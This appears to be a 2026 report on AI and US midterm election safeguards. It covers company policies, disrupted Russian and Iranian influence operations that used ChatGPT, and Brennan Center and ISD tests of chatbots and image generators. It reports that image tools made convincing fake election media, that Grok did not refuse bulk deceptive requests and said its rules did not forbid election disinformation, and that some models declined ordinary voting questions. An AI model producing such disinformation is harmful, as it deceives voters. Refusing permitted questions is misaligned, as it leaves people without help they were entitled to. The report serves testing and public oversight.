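Removal counts are a poor measure of enforcement. Facebook said it removed more than 265,000 posts in the United States for voter interference between March 2020 and election day, but nobody knows how many it missed. A higher count could mean stricter checks or more such posts.

Tests with ads are more informative, because the tester knows what a platform should have caught. In October 2024 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight ads with false or threatening election content to three platforms, and withdrew them before anyone could see them. TikTok approved four, although it bans all political ads, and Facebook approved one. YouTube approved four but would not run any until the advertiser provided identification. That requirement deters an anonymous sender even when content review fails. The sample was very small, and the platforms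 may perform differently in 2026.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by October 26, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The count does not show how many of the claims the platforms removed or how many people saw them, and NewsGuard did not establish that AI had produced all of them.

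### What AI companies forbid

OpenAI has the most detailed public rules, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It bans using its products to interfere in elections, discourage people from taking part ("demobilization") or deceive people about the origin of AI content. It also bans mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and does not accept political ads. Campaigns may use its tools for work such as internal briefings and translation.

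The table compares five companies, using Bernard's survey from June 2026 and OpenAI's later update.

| Company | Rules on election misuse | Help with voting questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans interference, discouraging participation and mass campaign messaging | Voting data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and results from the Associated Press |
| Anthropic | Similar bans, plus bans on misinformation | Banners linking to Democracy Works |
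| Google | Search, ad and YouTube rules against deception; its election page does not describe safeguards for its image and video tools | Links to official sources |
| Meta | The terms for its Llama models forbid disinformation; its election statement does not describe safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot | None described |
| xAI | No clear election policy | None described |

OpenAI's rules go further than any law described so far. Using ChatGPT to write an invented activist's boycott posts would break its bans on demobilisation and on deception about origin. The rules are harder to enforce, because a student writing about W. E. B. Du Bois and an operator writing for a fake persona might make the same request. The company can rarely tell them apart from one request, so it has to look for patterns, such as many accounts producing the same argument under different names.

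On October 20, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced a further safeguard. When someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a realistic picture. This leaves room for satire, and few people would mistake a cartoon for evidence. But the safeguard does not cover text, and a cartoon can still include a false election date.

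### What the companies caught

AI companies publish reports on some of the operations they shut down. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America. Most of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some aimed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The local staff apparently did not know who employed them, and much of what the centre published was their own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The method is similar to that of the 2020 network in Ghana. The operators used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports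 to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which showed OpenAI what they believed they had achieved. People reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate, so the company checked the claims. Placing stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than using fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, its first at that level, on a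 six-step scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Reach of that kind shows that people repeated the claims, but not that anyone changed their mind.

Press accounts of the two operations do not mention messages against voting. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case closer to the impersonation that concerns targeted communities. Operators invented personas based in the United States, some of them Chinese immigrants, and used them to encourage an influencer to criticise the country. Reaching a community through someone who already has a following takes less work than building an audience from nothing, and it spares an operator much of what the IRA spent two years doing.

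Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It devotes 40 pages to influence operations, more than to any of the other six kinds of misuse. The actors in cases across the report include state propaganda institutions, suspected state-sponsored groups and politically motivated individuals. Only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, used Anthropic's most powerful models. This may be because the other operators did not need those models, or because the models had been available for less time.

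### What misuse reports leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases in its reports are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate how common an abuse is or whether it is growing. A routine operation that sent false polling places to a few thousand phones might never appear in such a report, even if the company had caught it.

Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly use several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for another company's video tool. OpenAI could see the instructions but not necessarily the videos or who watched them. According to Bernard, Google's recent bulletin on influence operations mentions no campaign that used Google's generative tools.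 There may have been no such campaigns, or Google may not have found or reported them.

The reports also depend on operators being careless. OpenAI mostly did not see the Russian operators using its models to make campaign content, but it could describe their work in detail because they wrote their office paperwork in ChatGPT. An operator who used AI only to reword a false voting rule would leave much less evidence.

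### The Brennan Center's tests

Independent tests can show what a company's safeguards miss. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran a series of them between February and August 2026. The chatbots it tested did well on text but badly on images, video and audio.

In the first test, researchers drew on the social media feeds of real election deniers to pose as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, and put false election claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that none of the chatbots endorsed a claim, even when the researchers pressed them. However, half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the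 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study. Many of the broken links in the answers led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

Norden expects the chatbots to keep doing well on rumours, because the same stories about rigged machines and fake ballots return at every election. That reasoning applies less to threats, because a rumour about officers at a particular polling place this afternoon has no history for a chatbot to draw on.

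In the second test, which covered fake media, every image, video and audio tool produced some convincing false content. One picture showed a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. It is the closest to voter intimidation of the examples the researchers describe, and it would most frighten people who already worry about immigration officers. Most chatbots refused to help produce deceptive material in bulk, but Grok did not refuse, and one of its replies stated that its rules did not list election disinformation as forbidden.

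Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves, and some attributed the pictures to real events or photographers. The researchers repeated the test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots did not look for the hidden disclosures the Act requires. Norden singled out Gemini as the exception. It read the hidden data, did better, and presented the result as one piece of evidence rather than a verdict.

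### The October retest

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers retested six image generators in October, only one company had made real safety improvements.

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes; its faster and slower versions applied different standards | Consistently drew cartoons; OpenAI had closed the gap between versions |
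| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

Google still adds a hidden watermark to images made with its AI tools, which investigators can check, but voters who scroll past such an image on their phones get no warning.

The improvement at OpenAI suggests the others could do the same. OpenAI does not credit the Brennan Center for its change, and it had published its main election commitments by June, about two months before the Center released its study. Norden said the Center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published, and all had been receptive so far. The companies' own promises have a poor record. Many of them signed an accord on election deepfakes at a security conference in Munich in 2024, but Norden could no longer find its website or any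 recent reports on the companies' compliance.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found in 2024 that four image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, but its tests used different requests and tools, so its results and these do not form a trend. Refusal counts are also a poor measure. OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the 2024 candidates in the month before the election, according to Greene et al. (2025). Many of the people who asked were probably curious or joking, and the count does not include similar requests that succeeded.

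The tests show that fake images of a raid or a stuffed ballot box are easy to make, but no one has measured whether they keep people from voting.

### Models that anyone can run

All these safeguards work because the AI company runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse a request, keep a record, close the account and answer a subpoena. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer then cannot see requests, close accounts or recall the copies. People can also retrain a downloaded model, which can weaken its refusals.

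Llama's terms forbid using it to create disinformation, but Meta can act on a breach only if someone else finds out who sent the message. A missing label is even less informative with models like Llama, since whoever runs one may be able to leave the label out.

This matters less if a sender doesn't need the best available model, and a suppression message probably doesn't require one. The organisers of the 1990 postcards used a printer. A false polling date requires no persuasion, and even for messages that do, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and instructions affected persuasion more than a model's size did.

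Some operators nevertheless keep using commercial chatbots. The Russians in OpenAI's October report disguised their location because the company does not offer its service where they were. Convenience seems to have outweighed the risk of exposure for them. Operators who avoided commercial chatbots would not appear in any company's report, so the documented cases cannot show how many there are.

Stricter rules at AI companies are worth having because they probably stop casual senders and make others work harder, but they cannot stop a determined sender. The message still has to reach people through a phone carrier, an online ad seller or a social media platform, whichever model made it. Those companies can check the sender's phone number, payment or account without knowing whether AI was involved.

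### Where a doubtful voter can check a message

Some voters now ask a chatbot about a suspicious message. Bode and Groome report a Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but that is still roughly 21 million people.

Kevin Greene, who leads a project on digital conflict at Princeton University, audited the answers that chatbots and Google's AI summaries gave about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote. Most of these tools were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, though some models declined to answer. At that accuracy, if 21 million people had each asked one question about voting procedures, between one and two million would have received a wrong answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The language of the question also affected whether Google showed an AI summary.

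de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, got worse results. Working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, they put common voter questions about ten states to six models in June 2026. They compared the answers with official sources. The table shows the share of answers that were both accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet follow from the drops that the researchers report.

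| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. De la Fuente and colleagues counted correct answers as failures if they left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or a form of identification. Only 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and the 88% that were neither is not far below Greene's range. De la Fuente's team also chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, where errors are more likely. Still, some answers were plainly wrong, and Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

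The researchers asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. They had to question Meta's model by hand, so its scores are not strictly comparable. Other studies reached similar conclusions but reported worse results. In May, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* found that answers from ChatGPT and Google were incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving.

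In Spanish, 18% of the answers were outdated or wrong. The larger problem was answers that gave the right basic fact but left out the exceptions or steps a person needs to act on it. These gaps matter because senders have targeted Spanish speakers before, in the Orange County letter of 2006 and in one of Mackey's images. A naturalised citizen who receives a Spanish message about eligibility and checks it in Spanish gets less reliable help than an English speaker. After De la Fuente and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI announced in October that its voting data from Democracy Works was live in all languages, which may have narrowed the gap.

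They also asked the models misleading questions about topics such as voting machines, drop boxes and noncitizen voting. No model affirmed the false claims more than 4% of the time, and the results were similar in Spanish. Chatbots are therefore fairly reliable on well-known rumours but less reliable on the exact rules in a particular county. Neither they nor the Brennan Center reported testing the questions a frightened voter would ask, such as whether police use mail ballot records or whether immigration officers will be at the polls.

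For now, a chatbot is a reasonable place to start if it links to an official page and the voter reads that page. Chatbots are unreliable for checking whether a picture is real. Ahmed recommends contacting the local or county election office with any question about casting a ballot, which is sound advice for people who trust that office.

Election offices can also improve what chatbots tell people. Officials and civil society groups produced most of the sources the models cited, so de la Fuente and colleagues urge them to keep their pages current and open to the software that AI companies use to read the web. An office that posts a correction in English and Spanish within hours gives chatbots an accurate source to cite and local groups something to forward. Voters who would not ring the county themselves may still believe the correction when it comes from a church or tenants' association that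 has rung the county for them.
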